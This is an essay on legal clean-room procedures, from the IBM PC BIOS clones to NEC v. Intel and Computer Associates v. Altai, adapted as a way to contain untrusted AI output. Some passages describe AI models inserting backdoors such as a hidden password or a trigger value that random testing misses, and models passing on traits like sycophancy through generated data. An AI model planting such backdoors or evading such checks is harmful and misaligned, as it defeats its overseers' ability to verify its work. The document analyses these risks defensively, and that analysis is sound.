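# Clean-room isolation as a way to contain untrusted AI output

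## What a clean room does, and what changes when the source is an AI model

A clean room is a procedure for making something new and being able to show that none of it was copied from a particular existing work. One group studies the existing work and writes down what it does. A second group, whose members have never seen the work, builds a replacement from that description alone. Software companies used the method in the 1980s to write their own versions of the BIOS, the start-up code of the IBM personal computer, and lawyers have since adapted it to disputes over copyright and trade secrets. Elkins (1990), in *NEC v. Intel*, described it as working under "conditions guaranteeing independent design and foreclosing the possibility of copying". The name also applies to the dust-free rooms where factories make computer chips, the "cleanroom software engineering" that Harlan Mills and colleagues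 developed at IBM to prevent defects, and the "data clean rooms" where advertisers match customer records without handing them over.

The arrangement looks attractive to anyone who has to use an AI model's output without trusting it. A model can write a device driver, ten thousand training examples or a recommendation about a patient's treatment, and its users may not know how reliable it is or what tendencies it picked up in training. Such code, data or advice is an untrusted artifact. If a wall with one guarded opening can keep a competitor's code out of a product, perhaps it can also keep a model's mistakes or intentions out of a safety-critical system. How well this would work depends on what lawyers designed the wall to stop.

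### Independent creation and unconscious copying

Copyright protects an author's expression of an idea but leaves the idea free for others to use. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, lists ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation as unprotected. The US Copyright Office's circular *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* adds formulas and algorithms. Copyright therefore protects a program's code and some of its structure, but anyone may write another program that does the same job.

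Even a perfect match is no infringement if nobody copied. The court that decided *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* in 1936 imagined a man who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and who by some magic composed it anew. He would be an author like any other. This is independent creation, and it is a complete defence. (Patents work differently. A patent holder can stop someone who reinvented the thing in total ignorance, so a clean room does not help there.)

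Direct proof of copying is hard to get, so courts infer it. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, copying is presumed if the owner proves that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see, hear or copy the work. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the similarity has another cause. Access and similarity together are therefore strong but not conclusive evidence. In a 1971 dispute over jewellery pins, the defendants had seen the rival pin and theirs obviously resembled it, but the court accepted that they had created theirs independently.

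Access is dangerous because people can copy without knowing it. George Harrison released "My Sweet Lord" in 1970, and the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued him. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, the trial judge, Owen (1976), compared the tunes phrase by phrase. Both use a three-note figure four times and then a five-note figure, four times in the older song and three in the newer, with the same grace note in the same place. Each figure was common property, but Harrison's expert witness admitted that he had never come across the sequence anywhere else.

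Owen questioned Harrison at length about where the notes had come from. Harrison remembered singing "Hallelujah" over two chords he played in a room in Copenhagen, then finishing the song in a London studio with the singer Billy Preston. He could not say when the three-note figure took its final shape, or which of them had come up with the grace note. Owen accepted that Harrison had not copied on purpose, but still found that he had infringed. He reasoned that Harrison tried out combinations until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he had forgotten.

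Harrison's side argued on appeal that he had composed his song six years after hearing the earlier one, and that punishing unconscious copying was bad policy. Pierce (1983), in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, rejected both points. He granted that simple tunes recur without anyone stealing them. But he reasoned that if copyists were excused because they had sincerely forgotten the original, copyright owners would face problems of proof that could seriously weaken their protection.

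A programmer who has read a rival's source code is in Harrison's position. She can sincerely believe that she wrote every line afresh and be wrong. Telling her to be careful does not help, because she cannot check her memory for something she has forgotten. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, a chapter of a 2002 legal treatise, concludes from the Harrison case that the job should go to programmers who have never seen the original, because they cannot copy it even unconsciously.

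The same chapter considers the shortcut of rewriting the original a segment at a time until none of its lines remain. Each version still derives from the one before, and the overall structure can survive, as a novel's does in translation. No court had ruled on the point, but the chapter argues that only something as drastic as a clean room would break the chain of derivation. A developer who tidies AI-written code until it looks like the team's own is doing much the same thing.

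### The parts of a clean room

Every clean room has a source, an exposed side that has had contact with the source, a clean side that must have no contact with it, a record, and one permitted route between the two sides, called the specification channel. Most of the design work goes into this channel.

The most detailed public guide is The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft by an American legal research institute. It deals with trade secrets more than copyright, but the procedure is the same. A "dirty team" examines the existing product and writes a functional specification, which describes what the new product has to do without taking anything from the protected material. A monitor reads the specification before the clean team does and sends it back for rework until the monitor finds no protected material. The clean team's questions, and the answers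 to them, can also go through the monitor. A strict but optional safeguard is to link every requirement in the specification to public information or to something the company had already documented as its own knowledge.

The clean team logs the documents, articles and products it consults, and the dirty team logs everything it passes to the clean team. Participants sign statements that they followed the rules. The Sedona Conference describes the aim as a setup in which violations remain possible but someone would almost certainly notice and record them. When a leak happens, the remedies range from removing the exposed person to scrapping the project and starting over with a new clean team.

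All this takes time and money, and American trade secret law does not generally require it. Following every recommendation also does not guarantee that a court will be satisfied. Choosing a monitor is difficult too, because an outsider is more independent but may not know the technology well enough to recognise protected material, while an insider knows the technology but has a stake in the result. The problem is worse when the source is an AI model, because there may be no list of what the monitor should look for.

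Process evidence, such as logs, signed statements and lists of who saw what, helps show how someone made a work. An artifact check tests the finished work, whatever its origin, for example by running a program against test cases or having a second engineer verify a calculation. Copyright disputes rely on process evidence because inspecting the finished work often cannot show whether it was copied. Two poems could be identical because one poet copied the other or because both wrote the same lines independently. Artifact checks matter more in engineering, where a braking calculation is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. Process evidence cannot show that the calculation is right, because a clean team can keep perfect logs and still introduce its own mistakes.

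### Three kinds of taint in AI output

For copyright purposes, a clean room has to keep out the original author's expression. AI output can contain that expression, as well as faults, backdoors, and traits of the model that produced it.

Existing rules already address copied expression. NetBSD, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, tells its developers that code from a large language model "is presumed to be tainted code". Developers may not add it without prior written approval from the project's core group. Hackaday's *NetBSD Bans AI Generated Code From Commits* (2024) traces the rule to the concern that models learn from millions of lines of other people's code and may reproduce some of those lines, under license terms that NetBSD cannot accept. A given piece of model-written code may be original, but the developer submitting it usually cannot show this.

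Faults and backdoors are unrelated to ownership, so wholly original code can still be dangerous. A model that writes a login routine might omit a limit on password attempts, which is a fault. It might also write the routine to accept a fixed, undocumented password, which is a backdoor whether it results from the model's training or from an attacker tampering with its instructions.

A trait of the model that produced the output is harder to point to, because it need not appear in any one line. Suppose a company has a model write ten thousand sample conversations to train a customer-service assistant, and the model tends to agree with whatever the customer claims. Each conversation may read well on its own, but an assistant trained on the whole set may still pick up the habit. A model's traits can also affect decisions. Suppose a committee asks a model to cut forty suppliers down to three.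 The committee then deliberates carefully and writes its own reasons for choosing one of them, but the model's preferences have already eliminated thirty-seven.

### Where the model stands

The obvious way to apply a clean room to an AI model is to treat the model's output as the source. Trusted people read the model's code and describe what it does, and other trusted people build from that description. The model's own code never runs in the product. This follows the same steps as the original procedure and takes most of the same work, since someone still has to write the program a second time.

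A company can instead put the model on the clean side and have it write the replacement from a specification, as some developers have done in AI rewrites of open-source libraries. The Sedona Conference sees some promise in AI tools here because they could reduce leaks between people, but only if the tools were not trained on the protected material. That condition is hard to meet for a model that has learned from a large share of the world's public code. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* notes that merely posting a work on a website does not prove wide dissemination. This is sensible for human defendants, who cannot have read every website. But software that collects training data gathers websites in bulk, so the natural place to look for a model's access is its training set. Even if the training set contains none of the protected material, the model is still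 untrusted, and a wall that keeps the old program out of the new one does not protect the company from the model's own output.

*Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) places a model on each side of the wall. A strong commercial model, whose makers do not publish its training data, writes detailed instructions as comments inside a program. A weaker model then writes the code from these comments. A developer could use a weaker model trained only on permissively licensed material and still get some benefit from the stronger one. How clean the result is depends on how much the comments contain. Detailed comments help the weaker model more than vague ones do, but very detailed comments may dictate the code almost line by line.

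The remaining option has no wall. A developer runs an artifact check on the model's unmodified output and uses whatever passes. This takes far less work than building everything twice, and it doesn't depend on what anyone remembers or what a model was trained on. It works only if the check can catch the kind of taint that matters.

### Function passes through the wall

The specification channel in a clean room is meant to block expression and let function through. This is the main difficulty in adapting the clean room from copyright to safety, because in safety-critical work the harm is usually in the function.

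An AI-written program that controls an insulin pump might have two faults. One is a memory error that crashes the pump when the patient's name is longer than the program allows. The other is in the dosing formula, which assumes that insulin leaves the body faster than it does, so a second dose soon after the first is too large. In a clean room, an exposed team would study the program and write a specification, and a clean team would build a new controller from that specification.

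The memory error will very likely disappear, because nobody would list a crash on long names as a requirement and the clean team will write its own code for handling names. But the dosing formula looks like something a specification should contain, so the exposed team copies it in, a lawyer confirms that a formula is not protected expression, and the clean team implements it as written. The new controller then gives the same overdose as the old one, even though they have no lines of code in common.

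The wall between the teams tends to remove faults in details that the specification doesn't describe, along with anything the exposed team left out because it didn't notice it. It lets through faults that look like requirements. An exposed team that writes its specification by recording every detail of the old program's behaviour will pass on more of these faults than one that asks what an insulin pump should do.

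If the team takes that second approach to its extreme, writing the whole specification from medical knowledge and ignoring the model's program, it keeps out anything useful in the program along with anything harmful. The team presumably asked the model because it might have a better dosing formula. A better formula and a subtly wrong one are both function, so a monitor needs to know about insulin to tell them apart, whereas checking for copied text requires no such knowledge. For safety, the reviewer at the channel therefore has to judge whether each requirement is correct, which is an artifact check on the specification.

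### More likely than not, and one in a million

Copyright cases also require less certainty than safety engineering. A civil jury decides about the particular works in dispute on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning what is more likely than not. A defendant who uses logs to persuade the jury that independent creation is 60 per cent likely wins the case. An engineer would not be allowed to ship a pump controller with only a 60 per cent chance of containing no backdoor.

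Rare faults matter when machines repeat the same task many times. If 100,000 patients each take four doses a day, the pumps deliver about 146 million doses a year, and a fault that occurs once in a million doses will occur about 146 times. Testing can rule out such a fault, but only with many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to drop below 5 per cent, n has to be roughly 3/p. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million trials without a failure.

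That calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, and a deliberate fault can break that assumption. Suppose a backdoor opens only when the pump receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying every such number at a billion per second would take more than 580 years, so even millions of random tests will almost certainly miss the backdoor. A reviewer might spot the number in the code, or a proof might cover every possible input. Failing those, it helps to know who wrote the code and what they had seen, because an engineer who has never seen the model's program cannot reproduce the number unless somebody has put it in the specification.

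## The IBM PC clones and NEC v. Intel: isolation designed to be shown to a court

In 1982 a company building an IBM PC-compatible computer could buy most of the parts on the open market, but not the BIOS, the code that starts the machine and does routine jobs for other programs, such as reading a key or drawing a letter on the screen. IBM held the copyright and had printed the source listing in its technical reference manuals. An engineer who read the manual learned exactly how the BIOS worked, but could no longer deny having had access to IBM's code.

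### Rebuilding the BIOS

Phoenix Technologies, a Boston software company, had engineers who had read IBM's BIOS listing write specifications for the BIOS's interfaces, meaning the requests other programs could make and the results they would get. Engineers who had not seen the listing then wrote new code from those specifications. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, which takes its account of the procedure from Wikipedia, dates the work from 1983 to May 1984. Phoenix licensed the result to computer makers. Compaq, a Texas start-up, had already built a BIOS for its own machines. Cole (2022), in *Re-implementations/Clean-Rooms et al*, a mailing-list post by an engineer who worked on many such projects, recalled that Compaq had separated its engineers in the same way.

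The specification had to describe how programs call the BIOS and what the BIOS does in response. To put a letter on the screen, for example, an IBM PC program places the letter's code in one register and a request number in another, then triggers interrupt 16. The BIOS draws the letter and advances the cursor. Existing software relies on those exact numbers, so the clean engineers had to know them, but they did not need to know which instructions IBM had used to draw the letter, or in what order.

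According to Cole, the exposed engineers in the "dirty room" could find such things out by reading published documentation and running test programs on the machine. They then wrote a new document describing what the machine did. Information travelled only from the dirty room to the clean room. Cole credits the term to Arthur Kahn, the lawyer who defended Franklin Computer when Apple sued it for copying the built-in programs of the Apple II. Franklin's dirty room wrote tests that exercised every entry point other software could reach, and recorded the results. Franklin's clean-room programmers then wrote replacements that were, as Cole remembers it, a few bytes smaller than Apple's.

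In his description, the dirty-room team gives its document directly to the clean-room team, without the monitor that The Sedona Conference now recommends, so a stray phrase from the original listing could pass through unnoticed. Lawyers also differed on how much the document should contain. *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?* (Owens, 1993) describes a first group that passes on the original program's "method" as well as its specifications. This was defensible because copyright does not protect methods, but a clean team that receives the method makes fewer decisions of its own.

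Cole's firm screened its clean-room programmers partly on trust, choosing people it was "fairly sure" had not seen the customer's product. Cole nearly always worked on the dirty side because he had read so much code from so many companies. The firm served IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and several of their competitors at once, so it kept a safe for each customer and put locks and video cameras on the rooms. No single person held all the passwords.

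The separation also made the firm duplicate some work. Four teams wrote versions of one networking system for four customers. The architects could discuss common problems, but each team wrote its own code. Later the firm turned a script written for IBM's version into a tool that generated code for all four. That saved effort, but a mistake in the tool could then affect all four supposedly separate products.

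The clean-room procedure could not rule out copying, since a stray phrase in the specification or a forgotten look at the manual could still have introduced IBM material. The account that History of Information quotes therefore goes too far in saying that nothing the Phoenix programmers wrote could have been copied from IBM, however closely the two programs matched. But the procedure gave Phoenix and Compaq a defense they could present in court, and neither had to use it at trial. Other clone makers had no such defense. In 1984 IBM accused Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer of copying its BIOS, and both settled and agreed to replace their code.

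### The engineer who had studied Intel's code

The IBM PC's processor, the Intel 8088, contained a program called microcode. When the chip receives an instruction to move a number from one place to another, the microcode breaks it into perhaps five or ten smaller steps that switch particular circuits on and off. According to *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023), a history of the later dispute between the two companies, the microcode in the closely related 8086 had 512 steps of 21 bits each. That is about 1.3 kilobytes, less than a page of typed text.

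The Japanese manufacturer NEC began by copying Intel's microcode. *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (Ingram, 1986), the first judge's findings in the case, records that the versions of the 8086 and 8088 that NEC started selling in 1981 were bit-for-bit copies. After Intel complained, NEC took a licence in February 1983. It then designed two faster chips, the V20 and V30, with its own microcode, and paid no royalties on them. A customer could replace the Intel chip in an IBM PC with a V20, which ran the same programs 5 to 30 per cent faster at the same clock speed.

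NEC's new microcode could not be a literal copy, since its steps were 29 bits long and it ran on partly different hardware. But Hiroaki Kaneko, who wrote most of it, had earlier extracted Intel's microcode from the chip and studied it. In a clean room, the code would have been written by an engineer who had not seen Intel's. NEC sued in December 1984 for a ruling that it had done nothing wrong, and Intel countersued two months later. NEC did not dispute that it had had access to Intel's microcode.

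So NEC had to explain the similarities, and it argued that the hardware left a programmer little choice. It also argued that many of Intel's short sequences were too obvious to deserve copyright. Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, rejected that second argument because anyone can divide a poem or a novel into pieces too small to be creative. He thought limits on a programmer's choice mattered only to whether NEC had infringed. He reasoned that the official who registers a copyright cannot know those limits, so the accused company should have to show them.

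### A rewrite that became a control experiment

By the summer of 1986, NEC's American lawyers thought they might lose, which would have forced the V20 and V30 off the market, so they ordered replacement microcode as insurance. That microcode became NEC's best evidence. One engineer studied Intel's chips and wrote a specification. On the other side of a firewall, a second engineer, Gary Davidian, wrote the code. He had written microcode for the minicomputer maker Data General and had never seen Intel's. According to the museum summary of *Davidian, Gary oral history, part 1 of 2* (Davidian and Hsu, 2019), the lawyers approached him while he was working at another company, Rational, and he left to take the contract.

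Davidian worked at home in Mountain View with the specifications, a software emulator of the NEC chip and a set of tests that his code had to pass. He began with the simplest instructions and regularly sent questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo. NEC had given him six months and promised a bonus for every day he saved, and he finished in 15 days. Babbage repeats the figure of $250,000 that Tim Jackson's book *Inside Intel* gives for his earnings, but Davidian disowned that number when Jackson put it to him. The emulator differed slightly from the real chip, so the code later needed some adjustment.

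His microcode closely resembled Intel's, which was what NEC needed in court. If someone who had never seen Intel's code had written something so similar, Kaneko might have done the same without copying. The resemblance could have been embarrassing in a product meant to look independent.

Scientists would call Davidian's code a control. A drug trial gives some patients a dummy pill to find out how many would have recovered anyway. Davidian worked under Kaneko's constraints but without Kaneko's exposure, so his code gave an idea of how much similarity to expect when nobody copies. The reasoning can be written as

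odds of copying after seeing the similarity = odds before × P(similarity if copied) ÷ P(similarity if independent).

Suppose a judge starts with even odds that NEC copied Intel's code, and 90 per cent of copyists would produce a certain sequence of steps. If 90 per cent of independent engineers would produce it too, the odds stay even. If only 1 per cent would, the odds rise to 90 to 1 in favour of copying. The judge can't tell which is true by comparing Intel's code with NEC's, because the comparison doesn't show how often engineers who never saw Intel's code would write the same steps.

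Davidian's code is a single control, so it gives only a rough estimate of the share of independent engineers who would choose a given feature. When his code shares a feature with Intel's, the feature is probably not rare among such engineers. When his code lacks a feature that Intel's and Kaneko's share, that proves little, because half of all engineers might still choose it. It would take about ten independent rewrites, all without the feature, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 26 per cent of engineers would choose it, which is 150 days of expert work at Davidian's pace.

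The clean room had other weaknesses. The people answering the engineer's questions worked for the company whose code was in dispute, so their answers were another way for information about that code to reach him. NEC's lawyers had also paid for the rewrite. If it had turned out very different from Intel's code, it would have suggested that Kaneko had plenty of room to write his differently, and NEC would have had little reason to show it to the judge. The Sedona Conference notes that a clean room can refute a claim of independent development as well as support one. In a fairer version, both sides would agree on the engineer and the comparison beforehand and accept the result.

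The comparison also depends on which constraints the control shares with the accused work. The parties agreed that NEC's hardware resembled Intel's in some respects, and Intel did not claim that this violated its rights. Davidian wrote for NEC's hardware, so any similarity caused by that hardware counted as forced. This was the right comparison for a case about microcode. If Intel had also accused NEC of copying the hardware design, the control would have needed an engineer who designed the chip from scratch.

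### Intel's evidence

Intel relied on more than general resemblance. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel vs. NEC*, written just before the main phase of the second trial, lists similar errors in the two sets of microcode, NEC's unusual speed in writing its version, poor documentation by NEC's developers and NEC's earlier bit-for-bit copying.

Davidian's 15 days weaken the point about speed. Although he started with finished specifications and ready-made tests, he showed that a skilled engineer could write all the microcode quickly without consulting Intel's. The thin documentation is harder to interpret, since engineers in a hurry keep poor records whether or not they are copying. It still hurt NEC's case, because Kaneko had studied the original and good notes might have shown where each part of his own version came from. On the earlier copying, NEC replied that its conflict with Intel had pushed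 it to develop its own designs.

The shared errors look much more like copying, because two people seldom make the same odd mistake by chance. Babbage describes one of the supposed errors as a bug in the hardware of both companies' chips, which both sets of microcode dealt with in the same way. Anyone writing microcode for that hardware had to deal with the bug somehow, so the match is strong evidence of copying only if there were many sensible ways to do it. A control rewrite helps to show whether there were. If NEC's microcode had repeated a slip that Intel's own programmer made and that nothing in the chip required, that would be far stronger evidence.

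The two sides also disagreed about the control, Davidian's code. Tech Monitor reported at the end of the hearings that NEC called it very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Both could have been right, because two programs can share most of their steps and still differ in ways that matter. Calling them "similar" also does not settle how similar Kaneko's code was. The useful comparison is whether, and where, Kaneko's code was closer to Intel's than Davidian's was, since only that extra similarity needs copying to explain it.

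### The ruling

The case took more than four years, partly because the trial had to restart under a second judge, Gray. The first judge, Ingram, had heard most of the evidence and ruled that Intel's copyright was valid when NEC learned that he owned $80 of Intel stock through an investment club. He eventually withdrew, although such a small holding could not plausibly have swayed him.

In February 1989 Gray ruled that copyright covers microcode, but that NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright. According to Babbage, he called Davidian's rewrite "compelling evidence" and accepted that the hardware might have required some of the similarities. He also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice. Ingram had excused the same lapse, which affected 10.3 per cent of the chips distributed.

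News reports disagreed about why NEC won. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* attributed the win to the forfeiture alone. Tech Monitor called the forfeiture comparatively minor, since Intel had failed to prove infringement anyway. Babbage's account supports Tech Monitor, because it treats the finding of no infringement as independent of the forfeiture. NEC kept selling the chips with Kaneko's microcode and made only a small number with Davidian's.

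Tech Monitor concluded that makers of compatible chips would probably have to show that their engineers had no access to the original code. NEC could not have shown that, but it won by showing that the similarities could have arisen without access. This defence is more useful for AI, because a developer often cannot show that a model was never trained on a particular program. The developer might still be able to show that the model's version is no closer to the original than versions written by people or models that certainly had no access to it. Anyone who measures code overlap in an AI rewrite, as in the later dispute over the Python library chardet, needs that baseline to interpret the percentage.

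Davidian's result would worry a safety engineer. If the hardware leads separate engineers to write the same microcode, it may also lead them to make the same mistakes.

### Atari and the instructions it did not need

Three years after Gray's ruling, a court of appeals considered a program that resembled another in ways the hardware could not explain. Nintendo's game console contained a chip that acted as a lock, and each authorised cartridge contained a matching key. Both ran a program called 10NES. The key sent a stream of data that the lock recognised, and without it the console would not play the game.

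Atari wanted to sell cartridges without Nintendo's permission. *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Rader, 1992) describes how Atari tried in 1986 to work out the code by monitoring the signals between the chips. When that failed, its analysts dissolved the chips layer by layer with chemicals and examined them under a microscope, but they still could not read enough of the program. In December 1987 Atari took a licence instead, which limited it to five new games a year.

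Early in 1988 Atari's lawyer asked the US Copyright Office for its copy of 10NES. He said Atari needed the program to defend itself in an infringement suit, but no such suit existed. After getting the source code, Atari returned to its peeled chips, transcribed the program's ones and zeros by hand, and used the Copyright Office's copy to correct the mistakes. It then wrote its own key program, called Rabbit.

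Rabbit and 10NES differed line by line, so a simple count of matching lines would have found little. Atari had used another programming language and a faster processor, and Rabbit had to include pauses so that its signals would not arrive too early. But the signals Rabbit sent to the console were indistinguishable from those Nintendo's key sent. That match is not evidence that Atari copied the program's text, because any key has to send the right signals to unlock the console.

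But Rabbit also reproduced instructions from 10NES that it did not need to open the lock. Nintendo's expert testified that a programmer could generate the unlocking signal in many ways, so Atari did not have to follow Nintendo's design to work with the console. Rader upheld an order that stopped Atari from using the program while the case continued. The ruling came before a full trial and found only that Nintendo would probably win.

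Atari's copy of the program from the Copyright Office was unauthorised because Atari had obtained it with a false statement. Taking the chips apart was not what made its conduct unlawful. Rader held that someone who rightfully possesses a copy of a program may do what is necessary to understand its ideas, according to Digital Law Online's *Reverse Engineering Of Software*. The exposed side of a clean room must likewise obtain the original lawfully.

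### Telling forced similarities from needless ones

The two cases suggest that similarity is strong evidence of contact with the original when it serves no function, but weak evidence when function forces it. Function raises the chance that an independent engineer would arrive at the same feature, which brings the ratio in the formula above down towards one. An independent engineer has no reason to include a useless instruction, so the ratio for a shared one can be very large.

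The law on functional similarity follows the same logic. Digital Law Online quotes *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which Accolade had taken apart Sega's game programs to learn how to make compatible cartridges. The court endorsed the principle that copying instructions does not infringe copyright when they are "the only and essential means" of doing a task. This excuses a match even when the programmer was looking at the original. Copyright law therefore permits some known copying, but a company worried about a backdoor would want to know about every copied instruction, essential or not.

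Several needless matches can together be overwhelming evidence of copying. If two programmers each make ten arbitrary, independent choices between two equally likely options, they will agree on all ten about once in 1,024 tries. But real choices may not be independent. Two programmers who learned from the same textbook may agree on all ten without having seen each other's work, which is another reason to measure similarity against a control instead of calculating the odds of a chance match.

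*Current Cases* (Brock, 1989) describes a dispute between two karate games for home computers. The trial court listed fifteen features that the games shared, including fourteen moves, a single referee and changing backgrounds, and found infringement. The appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that the shared features followed from the idea of a karate game, the limits of the Commodore computer or the standard way of treating the sport.

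That explanation is plausible for the moves and the referee. But both games also gave the player exactly 100 bonus points for every second left on the clock, and nothing in karate or in a Commodore requires that number. Perhaps it was a common choice among game designers in the 1980s, as round numbers often are. Asking ten designers who had never seen either game to invent a scoring system would have tested this. If seven had chosen 100 points a second, the match would have been very weak evidence of copying, but if none had, the court would have had reason to investigate further.

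The same care is needed with Atari's useless instructions. A programmer could say they were a precaution in case Nintendo later changed its consoles, and that might be true of an instruction that looks useless today. But the explanation leaves open why the precaution took the same form as Nintendo's code.

A company can also create needless features on purpose. Publishers of directories have long added fictitious entries to catch anyone who copies them. In a clean room built around an AI model's program, before the exposed team starts reading, someone could add a few odd constants that do nothing, and the monitor could later search the finished product for them. Finding one would show that something had leaked, but finding none would be weaker evidence that nothing had, because an engineer can leave out the constants and still carry over a faulty formula.

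## Altai and ReactOS: cleaning a project after taint was found

Phoenix separated its engineers before they wrote any of the new BIOS. Altai, a small Texas software company, and ReactOS, a volunteer project building a free Windows-compatible operating system, had each already released its code when someone accused one of its programmers of copying. The other programmers then had to work out how far the copied material had spread, replace it, and persuade outsiders that the replacement was clean.

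### Arney's printouts

Altai sold ZEKE, a program that controls when each job runs on an IBM mainframe. Computer Associates, a much larger company, sold a competing program called CA-SCHEDULER. IBM's mainframes used three operating systems, and a program written for one would not normally run on another. CA-SCHEDULER therefore sent all its requests through a component called ADAPTER, which translated them for whichever operating system the customer had.

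*Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (Pratt, 1991), the trial judge's ruling, describes how ADAPTER's code reached Altai. In late 1983, ZEKE ran on only one of the three systems, and Altai wanted a version for another. James Williams, then Altai's only programmer, recruited his old friend Claude Arney from Computer Associates, where Arney had worked on ADAPTER. Arney left in January 1984 and took ADAPTER's source code with him, although he had signed agreements not to.

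At Altai, Arney argued for a translating component like ADAPTER, and in four months he wrote one for both systems, which Altai called OSCAR. He had copied about 30 per cent of its code from ADAPTER, and nobody else at the company knew. Altai used OSCAR in three products until August 1988, when Computer Associates sued.

### The rewrite and its weak point

Arney confessed when Williams asked him. They went through OSCAR together, and Arney consulted the ADAPTER code to identify the modules he had copied. Williams did not look at that code. On a lawyer's advice, Williams then excluded Arney from the project and locked the ADAPTER code away.

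Altai's eight other programmers, none of whom had worked on OSCAR, wrote the replacement. They could not see the old version or talk to Arney about it. Williams gave them a short description of each service and parameter lists, which set out the information each routine takes in and returns. For example, a routine that reserves memory might take a number of bytes and return an address.

Williams worked mainly from the version of ZEKE that Altai had sold before OSCAR existed. This was sensible, because Arney could not have put any of ADAPTER into a program that predated his arrival. Eight programmers finished the rewrite in mid-November 1988, after about six work-months in total, or roughly three weeks each. *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992), the appeals court's opinion, gives the completion date as November 1989, but Altai had given every customer the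 new version by the end of July 1989.

The weak point was Williams. He had discussed the copied modules with Arney, the one person who knew ADAPTER, and then he wrote the specification for programmers who were not supposed to learn anything about it. If Arney had mentioned that ADAPTER handled two kinds of request in a single routine, Williams might have combined them in a parameter list, perhaps without remembering why it seemed natural. The programmers could then have followed every rule and still reproduced that part of ADAPTER's design. Pratt describes no independent monitor who read the lists before the programmers did.

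Altai could have avoided this without much extra work. Williams could have drawn up the inventory of copied modules with Arney, and one of the other eight programmers could have written the parameter lists from the old version of ZEKE without speaking to either of them. That would have left seven to write the code.

The inventory was a second weakness. Altai wanted to keep the parts of OSCAR it legitimately could, so it relied on Arney, who had hidden the copying for four years, to identify them. Computer Associates could check his answers against its own code. A company that asks a suspect AI model to list the lines it has tampered with relies on a similarly doubtful source, but usually has no original code to check the list against.

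### Assuming access and judging the program

Computer Associates argued that Williams had gained indirect access to ADAPTER by talking with Arney, particularly while preparing the parameter lists. Pratt called this a difficult question of fact. Without answering it, he assumed that Altai had access and asked whether the new program, OSCAR 3.5, was substantially similar to ADAPTER. He found that Altai's staff had acted in good faith, used reasonable means and taken nothing from the ADAPTER code, but he decided the infringement claim by comparing the programs themselves for copied expression.

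Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Pratt had appointed as the court's expert, gave each kind of similarity a weight. He gave the code 1,000, and the parameter lists and the macros, which are single instructions that set off a series of operations, 100 each. The list of services got 1 and the overall organisation got 0. Virtually no identical lines of code remained, so Computer Associates lost on the item that made up 83 per cent of the total weight.

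Davis could not tell whether Altai had copied the parameter lists and macros to any significant extent. He asked both sides' experts for more evidence, but they did not send enough. Computer Associates had the burden of proof, so it lost on those items as well.

Williams wrote the parameter lists after talking to Arney. The court's expert therefore could not clear them, and they were the part of the program where a leak was most likely. Altai won on the parameter lists because the other side had to prove copying. For a pump controller, the developer should instead have to show that the doubtful part is safe. Davis's weights would also need to change, because a parameter list that leaves out the size of a block of memory can crash the whole program, however little of the text it takes up.

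### Abstraction, filtration, comparison

On appeal, Computer Associates argued that Altai had kept ADAPTER's structure while replacing the code. An earlier appeals court, in a case about dental laboratory software, had treated a program's overall purpose as its one unprotected idea and almost everything else as protected expression. Walker thought this was far too broad, since a program consists of many smaller programs, each with its own idea. He set out a three-step comparison.

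In the first step, abstraction, the court breaks the original program down into levels, from the lines of code through the modules and parameter lists up to its overall purpose. In filtration, the court removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level, including ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and public-domain material. In comparison, the court checks whether the accused program copied any of what remains, and how important the copied part is to the original as a whole.

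Walker explains program design using a business ledger, and the same example can illustrate the test. Suppose company A's ledger program has 20 structural features and company B's program shares 12 of them. A judge would filter out the shared module that adds up what a customer owes, because any ledger needs one. The judge would also filter out the date format, which the operating system supplies, the fast method both programs use to search their accounts, and the interest formula, which comes from a textbook.

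Suppose the judge removes 14 of A's 20 features in this way, including 11 of the 12 that B's program shares. B's program then shares one of the remaining six, because both programs sort late payers into groups at 11, 23 and 41 days. The judge still has to decide how much that odd grouping matters to A's program, and it might matter a great deal.

The result can also depend on whose program the judge filters. Pratt had filtered Altai's, but Walker said that future courts should start with the accuser's. If the accused program has 200 features, one copied feature looks trivial beside the other 199, even if it is the most original part of the accuser's program.

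The efficiency filter extends NEC's argument from constraints. Programmers generally look for efficient solutions, and there may be only a few, so Walker reasoned that a shared efficient structure may indicate independent work as readily as copying. He accepted Pratt's findings and agreed that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe.

### Paying for the first version

Altai admitted that the original OSCAR infringed, so Pratt only had to set the damages. Computer Associates' expert asked for about $13.9 million, while Altai's said $115,000. Pratt found neither convincing. He decided that the copied part accounted for a third of OSCAR's value, and OSCAR for a third of the value of the products containing it, so the copied part accounted for one-ninth of those products' value.

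He then took Computer Associates' estimate of $3.5 million in lost earnings and deducted $500,000 for sales it would have lost anyway because of its higher prices, and another $500,000 for costs it had left out. To one-ninth of the remainder he added a third of Altai's $260,000 profit:

($3,500,000 − $500,000 − $500,000) ÷ 9 + $260,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $277,777 + $86,667 = $364,444.

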